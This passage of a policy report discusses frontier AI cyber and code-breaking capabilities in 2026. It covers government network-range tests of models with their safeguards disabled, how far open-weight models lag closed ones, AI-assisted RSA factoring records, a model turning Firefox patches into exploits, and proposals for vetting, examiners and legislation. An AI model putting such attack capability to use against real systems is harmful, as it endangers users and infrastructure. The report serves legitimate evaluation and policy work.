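| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

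GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the staff had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

The model succeeded in all twelve runs, so it is very reliable on this network, but twelve runs are too few to tell whether its true success rate is 80 per cent or 99 per cent. If the rate were below about 78 per cent, twelve successes in twelve independent runs would happen less than one time in twenty.

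The test also differed a lot from an attack on a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A person using the public version would face the safeguards, and probably defenders too. Turning the safeguards off was still the right choice for a government that wants to know the worst case, because someone who stole the model weights could do the same.

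The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the model's public release and about a month after the White House dropped its objection to early British testing. At the median cost, all twelve runs would have used about $2,000 of computing. The main expense was the five months of skilled work on the range. After only days of testing the first capable model, the institute needs a harder test to detect any further improvement.

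### Can only the NSA examine top models?

VandeHei may well be right that no federal agency other than the NSA could deal with an encryption crisis. The NSA knows about secret attacks as well as published ones, so it can judge better than anyone outside the intelligence world whether a laboratory's discovery is new. Examining frontier models is a broader task, and other organisations have shown they can do much of it.

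Britain's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems since 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and its work covers biology and chemistry as well as hacking. The UK government says the institute's testing team is the largest of any government-backed AI body in the world. Private firms can also do serious cyber testing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, in which the model solved 39 per cent of hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

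Inside the US government, the skills are spread unevenly. Horizon surveyed the agencies in June 2026, and several have changed since then.

The NSA has one of the government's deepest pools of technical cyber specialists, and its AI Security Center works with CAISI on model evaluations. The size of the agency's budget and workforce is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how many people it could assign to a new model or what other work would suffer.

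CAISI, a civilian body, has a mandate to test models for cyber and biological dangers, and has experience testing foreign models such as DeepSeek V4. But the June executive order gave its parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role in the classified benchmark and the review framework. Horizon cited reports that some evaluation work was moving from CAISI to the NSA, a move that OpenAI and others in the industry opposed. If CAISI's specialists leave because of this, the NSA could become the only agency able to do the job, as some already believe it is.

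CISA has a large assigned role but fewer people to carry it out. By June it had lost about a third of its staff in a year, was on its third acting director, and had not recently had a Senate-confirmed director. It still had to help lead the work on the classified benchmark, order civilian agencies to improve their defences, and help local governments and infrastructure operators get security tools. About 250 recruits were waiting for clearances in September, but they would replace only part of the staff it had lost.

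The 17 national laboratories, which work with the Energy Department, may be the government's best reserve of expertise and facilities for studying frontier models. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia have classified buildings and deep knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and several laboratories have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The laboratories also hosted the first frontier models in classified settings. Their scientists would be better suited than the NSA to study a model that could help someone design a pathogen, but the June executive order gave the Energy Department no tasks.

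None of these descriptions includes the number of people who can examine a frontier model in detail. METR's assessment took about 28 person-weeks and covered one question at one company. Similar assessments of six laboratories every quarter would require about thirteen full-time evaluators, whom almost any government agency could afford. It would be harder to find thirteen people who understand the work and whom both the laboratories and the government trust.

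### Anthropic and the supply-chain designation

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its most capable AI suppliers, has hampered officials' own use of AI. Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial large language model approved for classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. In February 2026, Anthropic raised questions about reports that the military had used Claude in planning attacks on Venezuela and Iran. It also refused to drop contract terms that ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, although the Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes".

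The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. The administration began cancelling the company's federal contracts and switching to other companies' models. The government's decision widened the gap between what the public could buy and what officials who had relied on Claude could use.

The NSA was one exception. Breaking Defense reported in June that some of the agency's staff were using Mythos, which ordinary customers could not get at the time. Even that access was fragile, since parts of the agency lost Mythos 5 later that month because of Commerce Department restrictions.

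Anthropic challenged the designation in two lawsuits. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

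The court's reasoning applies to more than one company, since every developer of a closed model can change it or switch it off. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, describes the United States as a major customer for a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". His co-author Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies.

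### What NSPM-11 orders

GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported a growing view in the White House that security agencies were adopting frontier models too slowly. NSPM-11, the June memorandum that lets agencies help laboratories vet their staff, also acknowledges a "capability gap" between the models available to the public and those available to the national security workforce. The memorandum doesn't estimate the size of the gap, which is hard to measure from outside. One clue is that in June the NSA and Cyber Command were still studying how to put leading commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems.

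Section 4(a) of the memorandum required the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to change their buying procedures by 3 October so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. Other provisions gave officials 90 days to plan for enough computing power, including high-security facilities and a range for testing AI on national security tasks. Agencies also had to begin sharing data and models across their separate secure networks. It is unclear whether they met these deadlines.

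Section 3(b) of the White House memorandum could work against this goal. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have repeatedly acted against the administration's AI policy. That policy requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially change a model officials rely on unless the government knows and approves. The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, but experts who spoke to Breaking Defense had no doubt that the dispute had shaped it.

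An agency can grant itself an exception for up to a year, for example to test a model or meet an operational need. Its head must personally report the exception to two senior White House officials within 30 days. Such an exception could cover the NSA's use of Mythos. But the agency may have to give up the model after a year, which is a short time to build an intelligence system around it, so a cautious agency might prefer a weaker model from a supplier in better standing.

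Buying from several companies reduces the damage if one supplier falls out with the government. But it does not help much when a single company has the best model for a task, and each additional model needs its own security approval and space on secure computers. Funding for those computers is not guaranteed, because the new facilities and the test range depend on Congress.

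## How much time do restrictions buy, and what do they cost?

Restricting a dangerous AI ability probably keeps it scarce for months rather than years. Models that anyone can download have recently trailed the best public models by three or four months in general ability and by about six months in cybersecurity. Six months is enough time to repair a popular web browser but far too little to replace the encryption in a national power grid.

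### The lag of open-weight models

An open-weight release is irreversible, so it ends most attempts to keep an ability scarce. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long such releases take to match closed models. It compares each open model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

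The Commerce Department's June export order barred foreigners from Fable 5, but it could have delayed their access to a model with that level of general ability by less than five months. By those figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Fable 5, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November for anyone in the world to download.

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity than in general ability, where the research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months. In October, the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's combined index of cyber tests was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

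For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models in the summer on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview completed in April, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open models had been catching up. But AISI warned that open models might not soon repeat Mythos Preview's jump in ability, which may be why Epoch's later figure is at the top of AISI's range.

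Estimates of the lag also depend on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may tune their models to public questions, which would make the shorter estimate too low.

By June, Project Glasswing had given defenders a head start on thousands of serious software flaws. That month, Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that it was already too late to keep powerful hacking abilities away from criminals. Some people conclude that restrictions are pointless, but that goes too far given the head start defenders received.

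### Why the lag behind unreleased models is longer

All these measurements count from the date a closed model goes on sale, but a laboratory's own researchers have access to it earlier. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, describes OpenAI setting "an internal version of Astra" to work on ten mathematical problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. The public could not use Astra at that time.

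The public's lag behind a laboratory is the time researchers use a model before its launch plus the time from launch until an equally good open-weight model appears. If those periods last two and three months, the public is five months behind. This total lag is the relevant one for code-breaking, because OpenAI and Anthropic used unreleased models to find encryption weaknesses.

However, Chinese laboratories have unpublished models. When AISI wrote about open models in July, Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 but was not due to publish the weights until the end of the month. A government that can persuade or compel a company to share its work does not have to wait for the weights to be published. The open-weight lag is therefore a fair guide to when criminals will get an ability, but it probably overstates how far behind China's intelligence services are.

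### Theft, distillation and independent discovery

A restriction works only until someone gets around it, and theft can be the fastest way to do that. A thief who steals a written method for breaking a cipher can use it without access to the model. Limiting the number of customers doesn't prevent theft, so a government that worries mainly about spies should focus on the laboratory's security.

Distillation means training one model to imitate another's outputs. A rival can do this by sending a strong model a great many questions and training its own model on the answers. The rival needs access to the strong model but not its files, so limiting access to a short list of trusted customers makes distillation much harder, and a public launch makes it easier. Although distillation can't copy a discovery that the laboratory has kept secret, it can improve the rival model's general skill in mathematics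 and programming, which the rival can then use to search for weaknesses on its own.

Independent discovery is the hardest route to block, because the rival doesn't need to take anything. The two laboratories' separate discoveries of weaknesses in encryption are one example. Another is October's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that certain logic problems have no fast solution. In *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, Rousseau (2026) refers to more than one refutation, including Anthropic's. The groups may have known of each other's progress, so this is weaker evidence than two discoveries made in secret.

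Such research is also cheap. According to Willison, Anthropic spent $100,000 on an earlier search for cryptographic weaknesses with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI put the cost of each of its ten solutions at under $2,000. Willison points out that OpenAI did not reveal how many failed attempts it paid for. Even so, many companies and almost any government could afford a search on that scale if they had a good enough model.

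### Two factoring records in 16 days

Some progress in code-breaking requires neither a secret model nor a new idea. In 1991 the company behind RSA encryption challenged the public to split a list of large numbers into their two prime factors. In 2020 a team factored one of them, the 250-digit RSA-250. The computation took about 2,700 core-years, or the work of one processor core for 2,700 years (Schneier, 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*). The team spread it across tens of thousands of machines over a few months.

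That record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a factor of the 260-digit RSA-260. Hall reports in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that a member of the 2020 team estimated the job should take about three times as much computing as RSA-250. AI agents and graphics processors (GPUs) helped Lu, kjfriedo reports in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*.

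On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored a 270-digit number and posted the result in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). He had used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* reports that it used idle machines (Ivezic, 2026).

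Neither record threatens the 2,048-bit RSA keys that most websites use. The number Weis factored has 896 bits. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous monitoring site, estimates that a 2,048-bit key would take 35 billion times as much work by the same method. That comes to about a trillion GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs.

Old 1,024-bit keys are only about 30 times harder to break than RSA-896, according to the standard formula for this method's running time. Weis's 1,100 GPUs might therefore break one in ten months, if they had enough memory for the later stages. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that in November the company's agents, working with cryptographers, made attacks on these keys even cheaper. Three companies had advanced the same line of attack in under ten weeks.

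The records also show a problem with the NSA's idea of limiting how well commercial models can find weaknesses in encryption. Weis needed Claude to make known software run on different chips, which is ordinary programming. A safeguard that blocked such requests would also block a lot of harmless work.

### Mosca's inequality

Whether a few months' delay matters depends on how long defenders need. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the question in a short formula. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the years an organisation needs to replace its encryption, and *z* the years until an attacker can break the old encryption. Some of the data will be at risk if

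*x* + *y* > *z*

The last message that the organisation sends under the old system leaves *y* years from now and must stay secret for another *x* years, so the old encryption has to hold for *x* + *y* years. The formula assumes that an attacker can record the message when it is sent and decrypt it later. The messages at risk are those sent between year *z* − *x* and year *y*.

A restriction that delays the attack by *d* years changes *z* to *z* + *d*. Nobody has published a reliable value of *z* for the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found. For illustration, the table assumes that a hostile intelligence service would have a practical attack in one year and that restrictions delay it by six months, about the length of Epoch's cyber lag. It covers four imaginary organisations and counts only messages sent from today.

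| Organisation and data | Years secret (*x*) | Years to switch (*y*) | Messages at risk without the delay | Messages at risk with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company, one-time login codes | 0 | 0.5 | None | None |
| Online shop, order details | 0.25 | 1 | 3 months' worth | None |
| Power company, network plans | 1 | 4 | 4 years' worth | 3.5 years' worth |
| Foreign ministry, diplomatic cables | 25 | 0.5 | 6 months' worth | 6 months' worth |

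Only the shop escapes because of the six-month delay. The AI company would have finished in time anyway, and the delay cuts the power company's shortfall by only an eighth. The foreign ministry switches as quickly as the AI company, but its cables stay sensitive for 25 years, and a spy who records them this winter can read them in 2028 instead of late 2027. The delay doesn't keep any of those cables secret for the full 25 years, though it may still help the ministry, since old cables usually do less harm.

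New encryption does not protect traffic that someone has already recorded. Eisele demonstrates this with a program that switches to the post-quantum standard ML-KEM for new files but still opens the previous week's file with its original RSA key. Anyone who had copied that file and later broke RSA could open it too.

Switching late does less harm with digital signatures, because an attacker who learns to forge a login in 2028 cannot use that ability to get into a system in 2026. For live logins and commands, *x* is therefore zero. The power company would be open to forged commands from the day the attack works until the company finishes switching. The six-month delay would shorten that period from three years to two and a half.

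Under the formula, speeding up the switch can also help more than delaying the attack. Ma reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to finish their own switch "several years out". If that meant three years, their new deadline of mid-2027 cuts *y* by about two and a half years, five times the assumed six-month delay. They could speed up because they knew how serious the danger was. Operators who know less may move more slowly, and if secrecy adds six months to their switch, it cancels the benefit of a six-month restriction.

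Short restrictions work much better for ordinary software flaws, since a maintainer can often fix one in days or weeks. AISI describes the period before open models catch up as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models. The extra time helps only if those defenders have the staff to use it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of serious vulnerabilities in October that some called "Black October", and cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency response teams were under strain. If teams already have more flaws than they can fix, another month of finding flaws in private adds to their backlog.

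### Fewer people to check and extend results

A secret team can still do the most basic check on a factorization, which is to multiply the factors together. Weis published the two prime factors of RSA-896, so anyone with suitable software can check them this way. A single cleared cryptographer could do the same for a secret result.

A small team has a much harder time working out what else a discovery affects. Rousseau applied the method behind the refuted hypothesis to factoring less than 24 hours after the proofs appeared. The result does not endanger RSA, because existing factoring methods are fast enough in practice to make it irrelevant, but it shows how quickly an outsider can find a use for a new idea. The result also came with a 13-line statement that readers could check, intended partly to help others understand the original proofs, which nobody had yet explained in plain mathematics.

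If a laboratory published a practical attack on a common cipher, an attacker might adapt it to a second cipher by the next day, long before most operators had replaced the first. This is a good reason to withhold a working attack for a while, but not to withhold general mathematics or a list of failed attacks, which help an attacker much less.

### Defenders left outside

Early access first protects the people who have it. When they fix a flaw, everyone else may remain exposed until the fix reaches them. Firefox's developers, for example, publish the source code for their fixes before users receive the finished update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn these fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It did so for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Anyone with the model could have attacked users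 before they were able to install the fix.

Supporters of restricted access can reply that a repair eventually protects all users, including those without access to the model that found the flaw. The same is true of encryption, since a hospital can install ML-KEM without seeing the attack that made the switch urgent. This argument is convincing for widely used software with an active maintainer, but not for a billing system that a company wrote for itself twenty years ago, because no trusted partner will ever examine that system.

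Such a company can use an open-weight model instead. AISI notes that organisations can run these models without sending data to the developer. They are also cheaper. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The company would be searching with tools several months behind the best, but so would criminals without stolen access.

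### An advantage for established companies

Large laboratories have a commercial reason to welcome some restrictions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model scored only three points below the best closed model on a general index and cost 60 per cent as much. A rule against publishing the weights of capable models would remove much of that competition. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, compares control by a few AI companies to an earlier attempt by one company to "own the front door to the web". Mozilla also has an interest in this argument, because it makes an open-source browser.

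The restrictions of June 2026 mostly hurt Anthropic and OpenAI, and the voluntary testing framework apparently leaves out open-weight developers. A clearance rule would probably hurt small companies more. A large laboratory could assign a security officer and carry on with other projects while its researchers waited eight months for clearances, but a start-up with six cryptographers and one product might run out of money before the clearances came through.

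### Research moving abroad

If American laboratories cannot study encryption, researchers elsewhere still can, using models that are already public. The best open-weight model is Chinese and about three months ahead of the best American one, by Raschka's measure. A cryptographer in Paris or Singapore could download Kimi K3.1 Pro today to look for weaknesses in encryption, and no American clearance rule would apply. A clearance rule that shut foreign staff out of their own projects would also give them another reason to leave.

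It is too early to tell whether many people will leave. Anyone who leaves an American laboratory loses access to the best closed models and, more importantly, to the unreleased ones. That is a strong reason for most AI researchers to stay, but a weaker one for cryptographers during a pause, because they are not allowed to use those models on the problems they were hired to study.

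## What could governments change?

Governments could begin some reforms within weeks, using contracts and powers they already have, but they would usually need a new law to force an unwilling company to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the June executive order on AI relied mainly on voluntary testing, partnerships with companies and agencies' existing powers. Most reforms now under discussion would go further.

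### Small cleared teams in each laboratory

The narrowest reform would have each laboratory confine its code-breaking research to a small team, and the government would clear only those people. The NSA has already asked for something close to this. An agency would give the company a classified contract, and the company would put forward perhaps a dozen American citizens to work in a secure room on separate computers. This needs no new law, because the company and its researchers would agree to the restrictions in writing.

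The main benefit of clearing a company's research team is that officials could speak freely to it. At present, if an uncleared researcher rediscovers a weakness that an agency already knows about, the agency cannot tell them. A cleared team could learn that its discovery was already known, or that another laboratory had made it too, which would help the company decide how urgently to act.

*Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes a critic who objected that most laboratory staff have no clearance, so if the thresholds for government review are secret, researchers cannot know whether the executive order covers the model they are training. A cleared colleague might also be able to tell them whether it does, if the government had agreed to release that much.

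At the average pace for Top Secret cases, someone who applied in early December 2026 would receive a decision in August 2027. A laboratory whose staff already hold clearances could start much sooner.

Cryptographers object that a secret team has few people to check its work, and that the NSA might prefer to exploit a weakness rather than have it fixed. A contract could address the second worry by setting a deadline for reporting the weakness to NIST and the maintainers of the affected software, which only a senior official outside the NSA could extend. The shortage of reviewers is harder to address. Anyone who signs a government secrecy agreement must also protect the secrets for life and may have to submit later papers for review, so a cryptographer who hopes to return to a university might refuse to join. Small cleared teams are therefore better suited to handling a confirmed attack on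 a common cipher than to open-ended research.

### Vetting without classification

The United States already vets many people in private industry who never see classified information. Two of its vetting systems, for access to dangerous pathogens and nuclear power plants, offer useful precedents for AI laboratories.

The pathogen rules are based on a law Congress passed in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators. Any laboratory that wants to hold certain germs and toxins, such as the Ebola virus, must register with the government. Each person who will handle them must submit a form and fingerprints, and the FBI searches its databases for disqualifying facts. These include a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use and unlawful presence in the country. Nationals of countries the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism are also barred unless they are permanent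 residents, but most other foreigners can qualify. Approval lasts for up to three years.

The government can also refuse someone it reasonably suspects of working for a foreign power. That person can ask for a review and then go to court, although officials may show the judge secret evidence that the applicant never sees. For the most dangerous pathogens, the laboratory must also assess each applicant's suitability itself and keep watching for warning signs afterwards.

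At a nuclear power plant, the operator decides who may enter the protected area without an escort, under rules set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Applicants must consent to checks on identity, work history, credit and character. The FBI runs their fingerprints, a psychologist assesses them, and the operator tests them for drugs and alcohol. Supervisors learn to notice and report worrying behaviour. An operator that refuses access must give its reasons and offer an objective review. Operators also share records, so a contractor who moves between plants does not have to start again.

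An AI law could borrow from both systems. A company would register any unreleased model that exceeded a set level of cyber or code-breaking ability. The FBI would check everyone who could use the model without safeguards or access its weights, and the company would carry out more intrusive assessments of the few people with the greatest access. The FBI checks would cover government security files, which companies have no right to search. The law would not automatically exclude foreigners.

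The nuclear rules on Safeguards Information, which covers details of how a plant protects itself, might also carry over. This information is not classified, but only people who have passed a background check and have a need to know may see it. Congress could create a similar category for working attacks on widely used ciphers. It would face a stronger free-speech challenge than the nuclear category, because a researcher anywhere might discover such an attack independently through mathematics, which isn't possible with a plant's guard schedule.

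Unlike a biology laboratory, which can list the germs it holds, an AI developer may not know what a model can do until somebody tests it. The law would therefore need to cover models during development, giving each a provisional security level based on the computing power used or the abilities of the previous model. Otherwise, researchers could work with a dangerous model for months before anyone had to vet them.

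Companies could adopt most of the nuclear model now. Congress would need to pass a law to make coverage compulsory and allow access to the FBI's files, but this need not take years. The government published its first rules under the pathogen law about six months after Congress passed it.

A skilled insider can still pass every check. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist whose job gave him legitimate access to the spores. The stricter rules for the most dangerous pathogens followed that case, and the equivalent for AI would be to require a second person whenever someone copies a model's weights. But RAND, in a comparison of seven American security regimes, raised the concern that excessively strict rules could hold back innovation and shut out small firms. Basing the rules on a model's abilities would spare most small firms, though not a start-up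 that specialises in code-breaking.

Congress also has to maintain whatever it creates. A vetting programme checked chemical plant workers' names against the government's terrorist watch list until July 2023, when Congress let the programme lapse.

### Bringing experts in faster

Governments also need more of their own experts. NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI in national security, provides for an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of outside specialists agencies could call on. It is unclear how many people have joined or how many of them hold clearances. Defense One reported that the memorandum also directs the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, which could at least help officials learn whom to contact.

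Companies are not allowed to keep a reserve of cleared employees, but an agency can decide that its own reservists need access and clear them in advance. The Army Reserve set a small precedent in June 2025 when it commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels, including the chief technology officer of Meta and the chief product officer of OpenAI.

Interim clearances are the quickest way to bring in someone new, but they rarely give access to the intelligence compartments that presumably hold most of what the NSA knows about breaking codes. An expert with an interim clearance could help test a model's hacking skills long before being allowed to compare the model's discoveries with the NSA's.

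Mutual recognition helps people who already hold a clearance from another agency. A 2018 directive gives agencies five working days to decide whether to accept another agency's clearance, with exceptions such as jobs that require a polygraph test the person has not taken. A nuclear weapons scientist at Los Alamos could therefore move quickly to some AI testing work but might wait much longer for a post at the NSA. Officials could drop duplicate requirements cheaply and without Congress.

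Fellowships such as Horizon's are slower but leave more expertise behind. In December 2025 the federal personnel office announced a similar scheme, the US Tech Force, which aimed to recruit about 1,000 technologists for terms of around two years. Programmes like these can build a testing staff over several years, but they would not help much in the week after a theft of model weights.

The serious problem is conflict of interest. The people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them, and an OpenAI researcher who helped the government test an Anthropic model would see a rival's secrets. Agencies could give company employees general work that doesn't involve competitors, and reserve detailed testing for retirees and staff from universities and the national laboratories. This pool would be smaller, but its members would be easier to release from other work in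 a crisis that affected every AI company at once.

### Government examiners inside the companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper that names no author or sponsor, proposes stationing federal examiners inside companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to a company's facilities and systems. They would review safeguards while the company was still building a model and test whether the model could resist theft and misuse. They would deal only with national security and have no say over content moderation or business decisions.

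The examiners would work from a published scale of hazard levels. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write it together. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and each level would have its own required safeguards, as biosafety levels do. The paper calls for both the scale and an implementation plan within six months.

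Government examiners working inside AI companies would close the largest gap in what governments know. The existing review begins when a model is nearly finished, but these examiners could see what researchers were doing with it months earlier. Private evaluators already do some of this work, but only by invitation, and the companies can ask them to leave.

Several proposals would subject AI companies to outside examination, but they disagree about who should do it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Democratic senator Schiff (2026) wanted a law to require independent monitors at every leading company, not only those that volunteer. His later bill relies on private verification organisations. A blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) would begin with government examiners and add accredited private verifiers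 only once the market for them was healthy and could resist capture by the companies being checked.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that government staff could work faster and more independently than a new private industry, because there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine. But any review that can delay a release depends on whether CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has enough people. Six examiners at each of five companies would be 30 people, a small number for a federal agency but hard to recruit on government pay.

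Bank and nuclear regulators have partly solved the money problem by charging fees to the firms they oversee. The main regulator of national banks also sets its own pay scale, so it can offer more than most federal agencies. An AI regulator could do both if Congress allowed it.

Governments would need a law to require AI companies to admit government examiners, though companies can already invite them in voluntarily. In the meantime, the White House is pursuing a weaker measure. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that its Super Intelligence Task Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

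Examiners who spend every day with a company's staff may come to see things the company's way. Regulators have some remedies for this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally moved its resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years, and a senior bank examiner must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised.

Weak follow-up by examiners may be a greater danger than their friendliness with the companies they oversee. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, so its supervisors had noticed problems but had not made the bank fix them. AI models change much faster than a bank's balance sheet, so an examiner who finds a serious flaw needs the power to stop a particular use of a model and a superior who will answer the same day.

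Examiners would also create a new problem in cryptography. If an examiner saw a laboratory break a widely used cipher, the law would have to specify whether the NSA should be told before the people who maintain the cipher. None of the public summaries of these proposals addresses that question.

### A law with published criteria and court review

The Center for American Progress wants any temporary restriction on a model to come with disclosure, court review, and a possible override by Congress. These protections would apply whatever legal power the president used, including export controls, and would cover open-weight models too.

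Court review must be fast to be useful. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days and ended before a judge had ruled on them. A law could make a restriction expire automatically unless a court renewed it. Emergency orders that federal judges issue without hearing the other side already work this way, lapsing after 14 days unless renewed. A judge whose staff had security clearances could examine secret evidence in private.

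The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, proposes a different set of changes, most of which could begin without Congress. Liu points out that the director of the NSA helps to set the standard for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess models first, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not take money from AI developers.

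But the research centres depend on the Pentagon for most of their work, so they may be more independent of the companies than of the government. Involving them would also add a step to a review that lasts at most 30 days.

Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A hospital or water company could then see whether it qualified for early access to a model and challenge a refusal that didn't follow the criteria. This is probably the cheapest reform, and the administration could publish a first version within weeks.

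Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a simpler measure that developers can use to judge whether to expect a review. Export controls on computer hardware already work this way, with public figures for processor performance. Officials may object that published rules help people evade them, but a public measure of computing power would reveal almost nothing about the secret tests. It would, however, lead to reviews of some harmless models and miss a small one with unusual hacking skills.

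Three bills would go much further. Hashim and colleagues compare them and find them similar in structure. In each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards and limits on the pace of development |
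| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Independent verifiers | Approval required before any release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan | Independent verifiers | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these proposals with sponsors from both parties. They outlined it on 19 November in a release from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Targeted News Service dates the draft text to 2 December. The act would have evaluators test models before companies use them internally as well as before release, so it would cover the unreleased models that matter most for code-breaking. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research.

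Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, which would be September 2028 if that happened in March 2027. The emergency powers would only partly make up for this delay, because an official can only halt a danger that somebody has found, and the evaluators who would look for dangers would start later.

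The July version of the FRONTIER Act had a shorter timetable, allowing 180 days to write several of its rules. According to the Office of Representative Trahan (2026), it also included fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and required large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, even models they used only internally. That duty would make it risky for a company to keep quiet about a discovery like those OpenAI and Anthropic chose to report.

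Other bills have narrower aims. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July proposal to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. A 2025 Senate bill would require the Energy Department to run an evaluation programme and use the results to design permanent rules, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

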